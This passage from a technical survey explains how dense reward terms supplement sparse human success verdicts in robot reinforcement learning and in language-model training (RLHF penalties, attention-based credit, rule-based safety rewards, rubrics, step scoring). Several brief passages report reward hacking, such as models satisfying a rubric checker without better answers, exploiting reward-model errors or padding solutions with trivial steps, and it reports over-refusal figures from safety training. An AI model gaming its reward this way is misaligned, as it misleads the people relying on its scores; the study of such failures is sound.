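The tasks are too different for the table to show which method is most efficient. Four seconds is also too short for PBRR, because people would have to compare whole attempts or long sections of them rather than short clips. But people who compare recorded clips don't have to be present while the agent trains, unlike trainers who react to live behaviour.

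The number of comparisons can also overstate how much a person has to do. In the pandemic task, the 6,241 comparisons in a round came from 158 attempts, because the program compared each of the agent's 79 attempts with each of the reference policy's 79. A person with consistent preferences could rank all 158 with about 1,000 comparisons, and a program could work out the rest.

Success verdicts can produce comparisons in the same way, since any success is better than any failure. A program can make 900 pairs from 10 successes and 90 failures without more human feedback, but those pairs contain no more information than the original 100 verdicts. New human comparisons are more useful between two failures or two successes, where the verdicts don't show which attempt was better.

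## Automatic progress scores for robots judged on success

Most of the dense terms described so far depend on measured positions. Reddy and colleagues' drone got these from a motion-capture system, and simulators provide them automatically, but a robot arm in a kitchen may have only cameras. Even with perfect measurements, a designer may not know how to score a half-folded cloth. For such tasks, researchers now get dense terms from large models trained on images, video and text. Some of these models score progress from camera images, some generate an example video for the robot to follow, and others write the reward as code.

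### Scoring progress from camera images

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting*, introduce a method called KAGI. It gets a rough path for the robot from GPT-4o, a model that interprets images and text:

1. Before each attempt, one camera photographs the table from above and another from the side.
2. A program draws a six-by-six grid on the top view, marks points on the relevant objects and adds labelled height lines to the side view.
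3. GPT-4o receives both pictures and a written instruction. Its output is a list of grid squares with heights, which together form a path.
4. At each step, the program finds the square on the path nearest to the robot's gripper and measures the distance d, in pixels, to the square after it.

On the real robot, the dense reward is

r = 0.5 × (1 − tanh(0.02 × (d − 100)))

The tanh function keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The reward is 0.12 at 150 pixels from the next square, 0.5 at 100 pixels, and 0.88 at 50 pixels. Using the distance to the next square rather than the nearest one encourages the robot to keep moving.

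GPT-4o needs no extra training for this, but KAGI also uses a success detector, which Lee, Xie and colleagues trained separately for each real task on 100 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. Half of the demonstrations showed how to undo the task, so that the robot could practise without someone resetting the table. The reward is 1 when the detector detects success and r otherwise, so the success signal replaces the dense term instead of adding to it.

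In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score camera images directly. The model takes a written instruction, the current image and two earlier ones, and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1 and a word for the robot's status, such as "miss" or "collision".

The training data consisted of 26,579 episodes with about 7.6 million images. Nearly half of the episodes came from a simulator in which a program moved a robot arm through five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. The program also introduced deliberate failures, for example by shifting the grasp target so that the gripper missed the object. It then labelled every image with a progress score that rises through the phases, falls after a failure and rises again if the robot recovers.

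On test images, the model's scores differed from the labels by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the best of seven other models. Some of this gap probably reflects familiarity with the scoring rules, because the test labels followed similar rules to the training labels, which the other models hadn't trained on. The error was much larger for recordings of real robots (0.259) than for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks (0.044). Leaving failed attempts out of the training data raised the overall error to 0.131.

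In LIBERO, the robot carries out five actions at a time, and the model scores the result. The combined reward is

R = success reward + (5 / T_max) × score

where T_max is the maximum number of steps in an episode. If T_max is 300, the model gives up to 60 scores and the program multiplies each by 1/60. The dense rewards therefore can't add up to more than 1, the reward for success. Without discounting, a failed attempt can't score higher than a successful one.

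A slow success can still earn a higher total than a fast one if episodes end on success. Suppose the robot could finish after 150 steps with an average score of 0.5, for a total of 1.25. If it instead waits through the remaining 150 steps at a score of 0.9 before finishing, the wait adds 0.45, for a total of 1.70. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 + score after each group of actions and left out the −1 at the end of a successful attempt. With this reward, waiting lowers the total unless the score is already 1.

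### A generated example to follow

A program can compare each image with a video of the task instead of scoring it against a written instruction. Recordings of experts may not match the current position of the objects, so DEG, the method in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), generates a new video for every episode. It uses an existing video generator, trained further on three to five expert videos of the task. The generator takes the first camera image of the episode and a description of the task, and produces a video of the robot doing the task from that starting position.

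A second network, trained on the same expert videos, measures how similar the robot's current image is to each frame of the generated video. DEG turns this similarity into two dense terms:

- The coarse term rewards the robot for getting closer to a target frame. If the similarity rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the reward is 0.05 times a weight of 100, or 5. The target moves ahead, usually by four frames, once the similarity exceeds a threshold, which is between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on the task.
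- The fine term has a stricter threshold, between 0.95 and 0.98. It rewards an almost exact match with a frame later than any the robot has matched so far. The reward is the frame's number, so matching frame 40 earns 40.

DEG can use these two terms alone or add a success reward, which has a weight of 10 in most tasks. A single late match can therefore give more reward than the success signal, so DEG depends heavily on the generated video showing a correct way to do the task.

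A drawer-opening task shows how rewarding a robot for following an example video can work better than rewarding it for getting closer to a target. Liu and colleagues found that a reward written by human experts for moving the gripper towards the drawer's handle could leave the gripper pressed against the outside of the handle, where it couldn't pull. The gripper was stuck in a local optimum because it had to move away from the handle before it could reach the inner side. The generated video showed the gripper rising, passing over the handle and lowering into place, and DEG rewarded each part of this movement.

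Both terms mattered in this task. With only the coarse term, the arm learned the general movement but didn't engage the handle properly. With only the fine term, it could grasp the handle but tended not to follow the rest of the motion.

### Reward code from a language model

When a simulator provides exact positions, a language model can write the dense terms as code. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, a system that gives GPT-5 a written instruction, a picture and a description of the simulator's code, including its test for success. GPT-5 divides the task into subtasks and writes a function that calculates a reward from the simulated positions. RDA needs no demonstrations or labelled attempts.

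The success signal is one term in a weighted sum. In the first version for plugging in a charger, for example, grasping the charger has a weight of 1.5, closeness to the socket 2, and success 8.

In each of five rounds, GPT-5 writes four reward functions for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid robot. A program trains a policy with each function. GPT-5 then examines images of the resulting behaviour, rates each subtask and revises the best function.

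In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package with both hands, but it leaned on the package with its torso instead. GPT-5 changed the code to multiply the reward for forward movement by the contact score of the weaker hand. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of the movement reward.

The robot was already delivering the package before most of these revisions, so a success rate wouldn't have revealed the problem. Over the five rounds, a separate rating by GPT-4.1 of how well the behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, but this is not direct evidence of what people would have preferred.

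The success measure can also be used to choose reward functions without being part of the reward. In *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 16 reward functions per round, and the method keeps the five from all rounds whose trained policies do the task best. The policies themselves train only on the written rewards. Programs measured performance in all 14 tasks. If a person judged 20 attempts per function instead, each round would take 320 verdicts, or about 27 minutes at five seconds each.

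### Dense only, success only and both

The table compares the three kinds of training. The percentages are averages over tasks, and a dash means the study doesn't report that comparison.

| Test | Success only | Dense only | Both | Source of success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Xie and colleagues: simulated bin sorting, 3 seeds | Second | Worst | Best | Trained detector |
| Lee, Xie and colleagues: 4 real tasks | 55% | – | 68% | Trained detector |
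| Fang and colleagues: LIBERO | Baseline | – | Similar or better | Simulator |
| Fang and colleagues: 2 real tasks | 50% | – | 75% | Not specified |
| Liu and colleagues: simulated arm | Struggled | Beat earlier methods on 10 of 12 tasks | Similar to expert-written rewards on most of 16 tasks | Simulator |
| Lee, Subramanian and colleagues: 12 simulated tabletop tasks, 3 seeds | 17% | – | 90% | Simulator |

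KAGI's dense term did worst when used alone, while DEG's was often sufficient by itself. This may be because KAGI's term measured only the gripper's position, and a gripper can follow the right path without holding anything. DEG compares whole images, so it can also reward changes in the object's position. The tasks and learning algorithms also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

The real-robot tests of KAGI also suggest that it saves human effort. Lee, Xie and colleagues repeated the tests with only 20 demonstrations and 4 failed attempts per task. Each percentage below comes from 20 trials.

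| Task | Success only, 100 demonstrations | KAGI, 100 demonstrations | Success only, 20 demonstrations | KAGI, 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering a cube hidden by a cloth | 80% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Sweeping almonds | 70% | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| Putting a spatula on a plate | 45% | 65% | 30% | 60% |
| Stacking cubes | 25% | 45% | 15% | 40% |

KAGI averaged a 64 percent success rate with 20 demonstrations, while training on success alone averaged 55 percent with 100. The robots with 20 demonstrations practised for longer, 45,000 steps instead of 30,000, but success-only training with 20 demonstrations and the same extra practice reached only 38 percent. The dense reward therefore seems to have replaced many demonstrations.

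The dense term may help partly by making up for a weak success detector. The detector became less accurate with fewer demonstrations, even though it only had to recognise success. Lee, Xie and colleagues reduced false successes by asking it four versions of the same question and accepting a success only if all four answers agreed. The dense term gave the robot guidance that didn't depend on these answers.

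A comparison with MOKA, an earlier system, tested whether the robot needed to learn at all. MOKA directly executes a path from an image-and-text model. When the objects started in exactly the expected positions, MOKA succeeded 60 to 100 percent of the time and outperformed KAGI on every task. When the objects were slightly displaced, its success rates fell to 15 to 65 percent. Learning from trial and error was therefore useful mainly because the starting positions varied.

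The evidence from DenseReward's real-robot test is weaker. Fang and colleagues evaluated each policy in ten trials per task, and the dense term raised successes from six to eight in stacking cups and from four to seven in putting a ball in a basket. Differences this small could easily be chance. Fang and colleagues also don't report how many times they repeated the training in LIBERO.

The real arm made only about 20 practice attempts on the first task and 10 on the second. A person could judge all 30 in two and a half minutes, so there was little human feedback to save.

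The benchmarks' dense rewards, written by human experts, reached 74 percent success on the tabletop tasks. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues found that language-written rewards from Eureka, an earlier system that doesn't look at the robot's behaviour, reached 87 percent. On four harder humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the experts' rewards. Eureka succeeded slightly more often than RDA on those tasks, but sometimes completed them in unwanted ways, such as throwing the package.

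R2E also compares dense terms alone with success alone. On a simulated cabinet-opening task, the average score over five seeds was 0.00 with the success reward, 0.12 with the experts' dense reward and 1.00 with Chang and colleagues' best generated reward. The generated reward had an advantage because a search had chosen it using the task score.

In most of the simulator results, dense terms make training faster or more successful. This would save human labels only if a person would otherwise have judged each episode. RDA starts with code that can already recognise success, so it saves no human labels. It can save a designer's time, but it uses 20 to 40 hours of GPU time per tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours per humanoid task.

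### What progress scores assume about order and visibility

A progress score relies on an assumption about which situations come later in a successful attempt. DenseReward uses the sequence from reaching to placing, KAGI uses the order of squares on the path, and DEG uses the order of frames in its video. These assumptions suit a robot that has to pick up a banana before putting it on a plate, but a robot setting a table can put down the fork or the knife first. If the example starts with the fork, a robot that starts with the knife may get little reward for useful work.

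A robot sometimes also has to undo part of its work to finish a task. If it has cross-threaded a lid, it should unscrew the lid and try again, but a score based on how far the lid has turned will fall as soon as the unscrewing starts. Training examples of recovery may help the model recognise such cases. Only 255 of the 12,481 episodes from DenseReward's own simulator pipeline showed a recovery, and every recovery followed a collision.

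DEG's fine term can reward the robot for matching any later frame of the video, even if it skipped earlier ones, so DEG handles some differences in order. This helps when the robot approaches an object by an unexpected route, but not when a valid solution never resembles the later part of the video.

The camera images also have to show the difference between more and less progress. KAGI uses two views because a picture from above doesn't show height. Images of the outside of a socket don't show whether a plug makes electrical contact, and a gripper may hide the object it is holding. Adding earlier images can help with movement, but not with details that were never in view. In Fang and colleagues' tests, adding two earlier images reduced the average error from 0.096 to 0.081, while adding a third raised it to 0.086.

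Because KAGI's path and DEG's video are made from the first image, they still lead to the plate's old position if someone moves it during the attempt. DenseReward scores the current scene, so it can account for the move if the plate remains visible.

These models can reward part of what the user wants if the user can express it in words. For the drone, an instruction such as "land facing the red chair" could let an image model reward the right camera angle. But if the user wants the drone to face whichever object looks most interesting, someone still has to judge the result.

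### When a person stands beside the robot

People training a real robot often do more than judge whether each attempt succeeded. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that learns from human demonstrations, corrections and success labels. When the robot goes wrong during practice, a person can briefly take over its controls. HIL-SERL stores these corrections with the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, and learns from all of them using a success-or-failure reward.

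Liu and colleagues added DEG's dense terms to HIL-SERL on a real robot arm with two tasks, stacking a cube and putting a banana on a plate. They used three expert videos per task and allowed up to 25,000 steps of practice. The robot learned faster than with the success reward alone, and people intervened less often. Fewer interventions save human effort even if the number of success labels stays the same.

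An invented example shows why these kinds of effort need separate counts. Suppose a robot practises for two hours with a person standing by:

| Human input | Amount | Active time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20, at 30 seconds each | 10 minutes |
| Corrections | 60, at 10 seconds each | 10 minutes |
| Success verdicts | 200, at 5 seconds each | About 17 minutes |

The corrections and verdicts take less than half an hour, but the person has to be there for the full two hours. A dense term that halves the practice time saves an hour of supervision, even if a detector supplies all the verdicts and the label count doesn't change. There is no such saving if the robot can practise safely alone.

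*ReF-HIL* (2026) also uses demonstrations followed by corrections, but changes how the agent estimates the value of actions close to those a person chose. In tests on five real robot-arm tasks, training started from 20 successful demonstrations per task. The evaluation measures the robot's success without help, the amount of human intervention and the speed of execution separately, so a drop in success would be visible even if interventions also fell.

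Success labels can also produce a dense signal without a hand-written measure of progress. *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) introduces RECAP, which trains a value function to predict the future return from what the robot sees. People's success labels supply the outcomes it learns to predict. The value function starts from a model already trained on images and text, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret images from a few robot attempts.

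RECAP calculates an action's advantage, the difference between what happens after the action and what the value function predicted. Suppose the predicted return is 0.6 before the robot grips a cup and 0.8 afterwards, with no reward in between. Ignoring discounting, the advantage is 0.2, so the grip counts as better than expected. RECAP reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no indicator and gives that indicator to the policy during training. The policy learns which actions go with each value of the indicator, and can then act with the indicator set to "yes".

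One success label can therefore help sort many actions within an attempt. The value function still needs enough outcomes to learn to distinguish promising situations from unpromising ones. It doesn't need a fixed list of phases, but it may misjudge an unusual solution that looks like a failure until the end.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops. Its value function uses only camera images and written instructions, and the policy receives the advantage indicator as text. The robot doesn't need the value function after training, so the extra model doesn't slow it down in the shop.

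The shop system labels every human correction as a good action, whatever its estimated advantage. This keeps a useful correction from being labeled bad just because the attempt later failed. But the robot also learns to imitate clumsy corrections, so the operator's skill matters as well as the number of corrections.

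## Language models judged on whole answers

Text generation has the same structure as a robot's attempt with a success label at the end. A chatbot writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each new token is an action, and the episode ends when the answer does. A person can judge the finished answer but seldom has an opinion about any single token.

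In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare finished answers, and a program fits a reward model to their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model then scores new answers during training, much as a success detector does for a robot, so people don't have to judge every one. The human effort therefore depends on how many comparisons the reward model needs. A shorter training run uses fewer of the reward model's scores, which saves computation but not human effort.

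### A final score and a penalty for each token

The usual reward has two parts. The last token earns the reward model's score r for the whole answer. In addition, every token yₜ incurs a penalty, which Xiao and Zhu (2026) give in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* as a difference of log-probabilities:

λ × (log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ))

Here π(yₜ) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the token, π_ref(yₜ) is the probability that the starting model assigns to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

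Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the starting model answers "Sydney" with 60 percent probability and "Canberra" with 30 percent. Training raises "Canberra" to 90 percent. The correct answer now receives a penalty of λ × log 3, or about 1.1λ, while a model that had learned nothing would receive no penalty for either city. The penalty measures only the distance from the starting model. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it contains no information about how to raise the final score and "simply acts as a regulariser", a term that restrains training.

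The restraint is useful because the reward model is a proxy. It learned from comparisons of fairly ordinary answers and may give high scores to strange text that no person compared. A language model that stays close to its starting point is less likely to produce such text.

Unlike a potential, the penalty changes which policy is best. Xiao and Zhu derive the best policy under this reward, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to

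π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / λ)

If the starting model gives a good answer (score 2) 10 percent of the time and a bad one (score 0) 90 percent of the time, the best policy gives the good answer 45 percent of the time for λ = 1 and more than 99.9 percent of the time for λ = 0.2.

### Spreading the final score over the tokens

Chan and colleagues wanted a per-token reward that does contain information about the score. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), gets it from the reward model's attention weights. These are numbers inside the network that determine how much each token contributes to the representation from which the network computes the score. ABC works like this:

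1. The language model finishes an answer, and the reward model computes the score r.
2. A program reads the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, averages them over the layer's parallel parts (its "heads") and rescales them so that the weights of the answer's tokens add up to 1.
3. Each token earns its weight times r.

If "The film was wonderful" scores 2 and its four words have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the words receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.2. A designer can also spread only part of the score this way and leave the rest on the last token.

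Chan and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the same because the redistribution is potential-based shaping. Their potential is r, the score of the finished answer, times the sum of the weights so far, so it depends on tokens that the model hasn't written yet. It also equals r at the end, not zero. The standard theorem therefore doesn't cover it directly. Without discounting, the conclusion still holds because the shares add up to r, so every answer earns the same total as before.

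The experiments compared ABC with the ordinary reward and with a version that spreads the score evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Task | Score on last token | Even spread | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
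| Replies to a user | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On film reviews, ABC needed fewer than half as many training steps to reach the highest reward that ordinary training achieved. On summaries, the intervals overlap. On replies, spreading the score evenly over the tokens achieved most of the gain, although it adds no information about which tokens mattered. The even spread also helped when Chan and colleagues required longer film reviews. There, training with the score on the last token became unstable and often lost a good policy after reaching it, while all the spread-out versions remained stable.

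None of this reduced the number of human labels. In each task, the methods differed only in how they distributed the reward, and the reward model relied on the same human judgements. For summaries, these were 92,900 training comparisons. Faster optimisation might even require more labels, since a model that raises its score sooner may also exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. Chan and colleagues mention this risk but saw no sign that ABC made it worse.

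Another limitation of ABC is that attention weights are never negative, so even the worst sentence in a high-scoring answer gets a positive reward. *RED* (2024) avoids this by scoring the unfinished answer after every token and rewarding each token with the change in score. If the score goes from 0.2 for the prompt alone to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the three tokens get 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6. These rewards add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, and the prompt's score is the same for every answer to that prompt. The method relies on the reward model giving sensible scores to unfinished answers, although people usually compare finished ones.

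### Rules that a language model can check

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI used to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. Unlike redistribution, which changes when the reward arrives, this method changes what the reward measures.

Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

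R = R_learned + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_learned is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. The φs are the grader's probabilities, including some for combinations of propositions such as "ideal refusal". The ws are weights. There were 18 to 23 such features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse firmly or refuse with sympathy.

A program fits the weights to pairs of synthetic answers whose correct order follows from the rules. For each pair, it minimises

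max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the learned reward gives a polite refusal 1.2 and a preachy one 1.5, so the loss is 1.3. If the grader is 90 percent sure that the second answer criticises the user and 0 percent sure about the first, a weight of −1.5 on that proposition lowers the preachy refusal to 0.15. The polite one now leads by 1.05, and the loss is zero. These terms are meant to change which answers are best, so they belong to the goal and aren't hints.

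People labelled 518 answers by marking propositions as true or false, and the researchers used these labels to refine the grader's instructions. If the labellers marked every relevant proposition, the feature counts imply about 7,600 separate judgements. People also had to write the rules.

For comparison, experienced annotators rated four answers to each of about 5,900 training prompts, or some 23,000 answers. The table shows how people assessed the largest models. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only when both of them are high.

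| Training data | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules gave the best balance, but the human ratings produced the safest model. The rules' lead over the helpfulness-only model was 1.3 points, only slightly larger than the statistical error. The gap was much wider on a harder set of unsafe requests from real users, where an automatic check found no disallowed content in 69 percent of the helpfulness-only model's answers and 96 percent of the answers from the model trained with rules. The model trained with human ratings again did best, at nearly 100 percent.

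Some of the excess refusals came from a flaw in how Mu and colleagues collected the ratings. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-rated answers, and the first model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test. They added more bad refusals by hand before the comparison in the table. A better-balanced set of human ratings might have done better still.

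Mu and colleagues also tested human ratings that covered only 518 answers. In medium-sized models, F1 was 94.1 percent with rule-based rewards, 85.7 percent with all the human ratings and 81.5 percent with 518. The share of firm refusals in the ideal style fell much further, from 94 percent with all the ratings to 1 percent with 518. With rule-based rewards it was 77 percent. This is unusually direct evidence that rule-based rewards reduce the number of labelled answers needed, though Mu and colleagues call it a ballpark estimate because different people labelled the two sets.

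The saving applies only to safety. The human safety data made up about 1 percent of the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the rule-based version still needed the other 99 percent. It also needed a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94 percent of propositions correctly, while one trained with about 0.5 percent as much compute judged 75 percent correctly.

### From rules to rubrics

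Since 2024, researchers have extended this idea from a fixed set of safety rules to a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each prompt. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the fraction that the answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the more general form, a weighted sum of the criterion scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls such rewards dense in its title. They are dense in that they distinguish many grades of answer, but unlike a distance term, they arrive only when the answer is finished.

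An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, and set aside a fifth of the prompts for testing. That left about 2,400 criteria for training. The settings imply that 50 training steps produced about 12,800 answers and required about 95,000 checks, each of one answer against one criterion. A language model did the checking for about $12. At five seconds a check, a person would have needed more than 130 hours.

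That isn't the same as saving 130 hours of human work, since nobody would train a model by having people check every criterion. A fair comparison would be between the time experts spent on the criteria and the time people would need to compare enough answers for an equally good reward model. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts and then declined, so more checking didn't keep improving the model.

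Adding up points also loses information. Suppose one medical answer omits a greeting and another omits a warning about a dangerous drug interaction. If each meets three of four equally weighted criteria, both earn 0.75. Larger weights for important criteria help, but Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that fixed weights still ignore how well a criterion separates the answers the model is currently producing. They borrow a model from exam scoring, which in its standard form is

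P(answer meets criterion) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The answer's quality is θ, the criterion's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. With b = 0 and a = 2, answers of quality 1 and −1 meet the criterion 88 and 12 percent of the time, so the result is strong evidence of quality. With a = 0.2, the figures are 55 and 45 percent, so the result is weak evidence. The reward is the answer's quality as estimated from its results on all the criteria. On four sets of tests, training with this reward scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion, which fails if one criterion asks for brevity and another for detail.

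A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without improving the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to reduce it.

### Scoring each step of a solution

For a mathematical solution or a long argument, the automatic score can come from a process reward model, a network that scores each step given the steps before it. Xiao and Zhu describe training one on steps that people have labelled correct, incorrect or neutral, where a neutral step is technically right but may still cause problems. Such a model can detect a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right number, which a check of only the final answer would miss.

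Xiao and Zhu give two formulas for combining step scores, which favour solutions of different lengths. One counts the correct steps, so a model can double its reward by splitting five steps into ten trivial ones. The other adds up the logarithm of each step's probability of being correct. Five steps at 90 percent then score −0.53 and ten score −1.05, so this formula favours short solutions, including ones that skip necessary work.

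Labelling each step takes more human effort than judging only the final answer. A five-step solution needs five judgements, although someone who has already read the solution may need little extra time to make them. Xiao and Zhu recommend asking about wrong steps that the reward model rates highly, since labels on obvious mistakes improve the model little. Singh and colleagues' robot chose its questions in much the same way.

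### When one score per answer is enough

Human reward for language models can be sparse in time, with one score per answer, or sparse because success is so rare that nearly every answer earns nothing. The second kind may be a minor problem for a pretrained model, which already writes acceptable answers much of the time, but this ability doesn't address the first kind.

RLHF for ordinary conversation has only the first kind. People can prefer one of two mediocre answers, so the reward model can score them differently, which provides a signal for training. Xiao and Zhu add that common training methods already turn a final score into a signal for each token. These methods use a value function, as RECAP does for robots, to credit each token with the change in predicted score. Xiao and Zhu also argue that many qualities of an answer only become clear at the end, so one well-informed score may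 be better than many poor ones.

Zhang, by contrast, thinks it is particularly hard to tell from one final score which tokens helped. Chan and colleagues' results partly support both views. Ordinary training worked well for short reviews but became unstable for longer ones, where the value function has to spread one score over more tokens.

Rare success is a more serious obstacle. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* with two small tasks: producing an exact film quotation and solving one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The sparse reward gave credit only for complete success. The dense reward for the quotation depended on how many single-character edits would turn the output into the target. For the mathematics problem, a language model gave increasing credit for reaching each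 of five intermediate results.

| Task and model | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | – |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | Nearly 50% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | – |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | – |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

A sparse reward can therefore work even if a pretrained model rarely succeeds at first, but it can fail if the starting success rate is too low. The rate needed also varies with the task. A starting rate of about 4 percent was enough for the quotation but not for the mathematics problem. Results from only one problem and a few models aren't enough to establish a general threshold.

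The dense rewards also had drawbacks. In one test, Clay and colleagues first taught the smaller Qwen3 model the quotation, giving it a starting success rate of 14 percent. The sparse reward then gave better final results than the dense one, probably because a near miss already earned most of the dense reward. In another test, they trained the mathematics model to avoid the correct answer before reinforcement learning began. Its average dense reward then rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

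As in the video-puzzle experiments, no person judged the attempts and the dense rewards relied on a known solution, so the tests didn't measure whether dense rewards save human labels. For an open-ended task where good answers are rare, someone would first have to write the criteria or label the steps.

In Mu and colleagues' work, demonstrations helped a model get past rare success. Before safety training, their medium-sized model never produced a firm refusal in the ideal style. Imitating synthetic examples of ideal answers raised the rate to 56 percent, and reinforcement learning with the rule-based reward then raised it to 77 percent.

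## Testing the combination and recognising its failures

A designer who adds dense reward terms to a person's verdicts can see whether the agent learns the task, but needs a controlled comparison to tell whether it would have learned from the same number of verdicts alone.

### Four ways to train the same agent

Suppose the drone trains on success verdicts plus a potential based on its distance from the pad. To test the potential, the designer trains the drone with four different rewards:

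| Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Shows how well the agent learns without the dense terms |
| Dense terms only | Shows whether the verdicts add anything |
| Verdicts and dense terms | The combination under test |
| Verdicts and scrambled dense terms | Shows whether the information in the dense terms matters |

A program scrambles the potential by dividing the room into cells and shuffling the potentials among them once, before training. The drone still receives shaping rewards, but they no longer guide it to the pad. Neighbouring cells now have very different potentials, which makes the shaping rewards larger, so the program scales the potentials down until the typical reward per step is the same size as before. If the drone learns just as quickly with the scrambled potential, the real one probably helped for a reason unrelated to distance, such as encouraging exploration.

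Multiplying the dense terms by −1 is simpler but is a weaker test. A reversed distance term rewards the drone for moving away from the pad, so outperforming that version only shows that a helpful term is better than a harmful one. A reversed term also keeps all the original information, which helped Cao and colleagues' agents succeed with a reversed prior.

The comparison then goes like this:

1. Before training, choose a target such as 80 percent success and a maximum number of verdicts.
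2. Start every version from the same pretrained policy, and keep one copy that gets no further training. Use the same automatic filter for obvious failures, and spend the same effort on tuning each version.
3. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds.
4. Save each policy after, say, 50, 100 and 200 verdicts. The version without verdicts trains for as many environment steps as the longest of the others.
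5. Ask a person to judge new attempts by the saved policies, in random order and without knowing which reward produced them. Keep these verdicts out of training.
6. Plot the success rate against the number of training verdicts, and again against human minutes.

The two plots can favour different methods. If the drone reaches 80 percent after 300 verdicts without the distance term and after 120 with it, the term saves 15 minutes at five seconds a verdict. A designer who spent four hours tuning the term would have to reuse it on 16 similar tasks to recover that time. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a reward for the same task by hand took the researchers two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

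The test also needs human effort. With four rewards, five training runs each and 20 attempts per saved policy, one point on the plot takes 400 verdicts, or 33 minutes. Three points take 1,200 verdicts, far more than the 180 the distance term saved in the example. The full comparison is worthwhile mainly for a method that people will reuse, or on a version of the task where a simulator can check success.

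*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows how often supposed improvements disappear in a matched comparison. It examines RDA, Eureka and similar systems that use a language model to write rewards. It tests 30 design choices, including several of its own, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, and these were simple ones such as summarising the feedback given to the language model.

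### How much 20 trials can show

A success rate from a few trials is imprecise. If a policy succeeds in a fraction p of n trials, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. With 18 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77 to 103 percent, which includes impossible values above 100 percent.

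If the version without dense terms succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its interval is 48 to 85 percent. Two equally good policies would differ by at least four successes about 24 percent of the time, so the difference of four here is weak evidence that one policy is better. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to between 85 and 93 percent.

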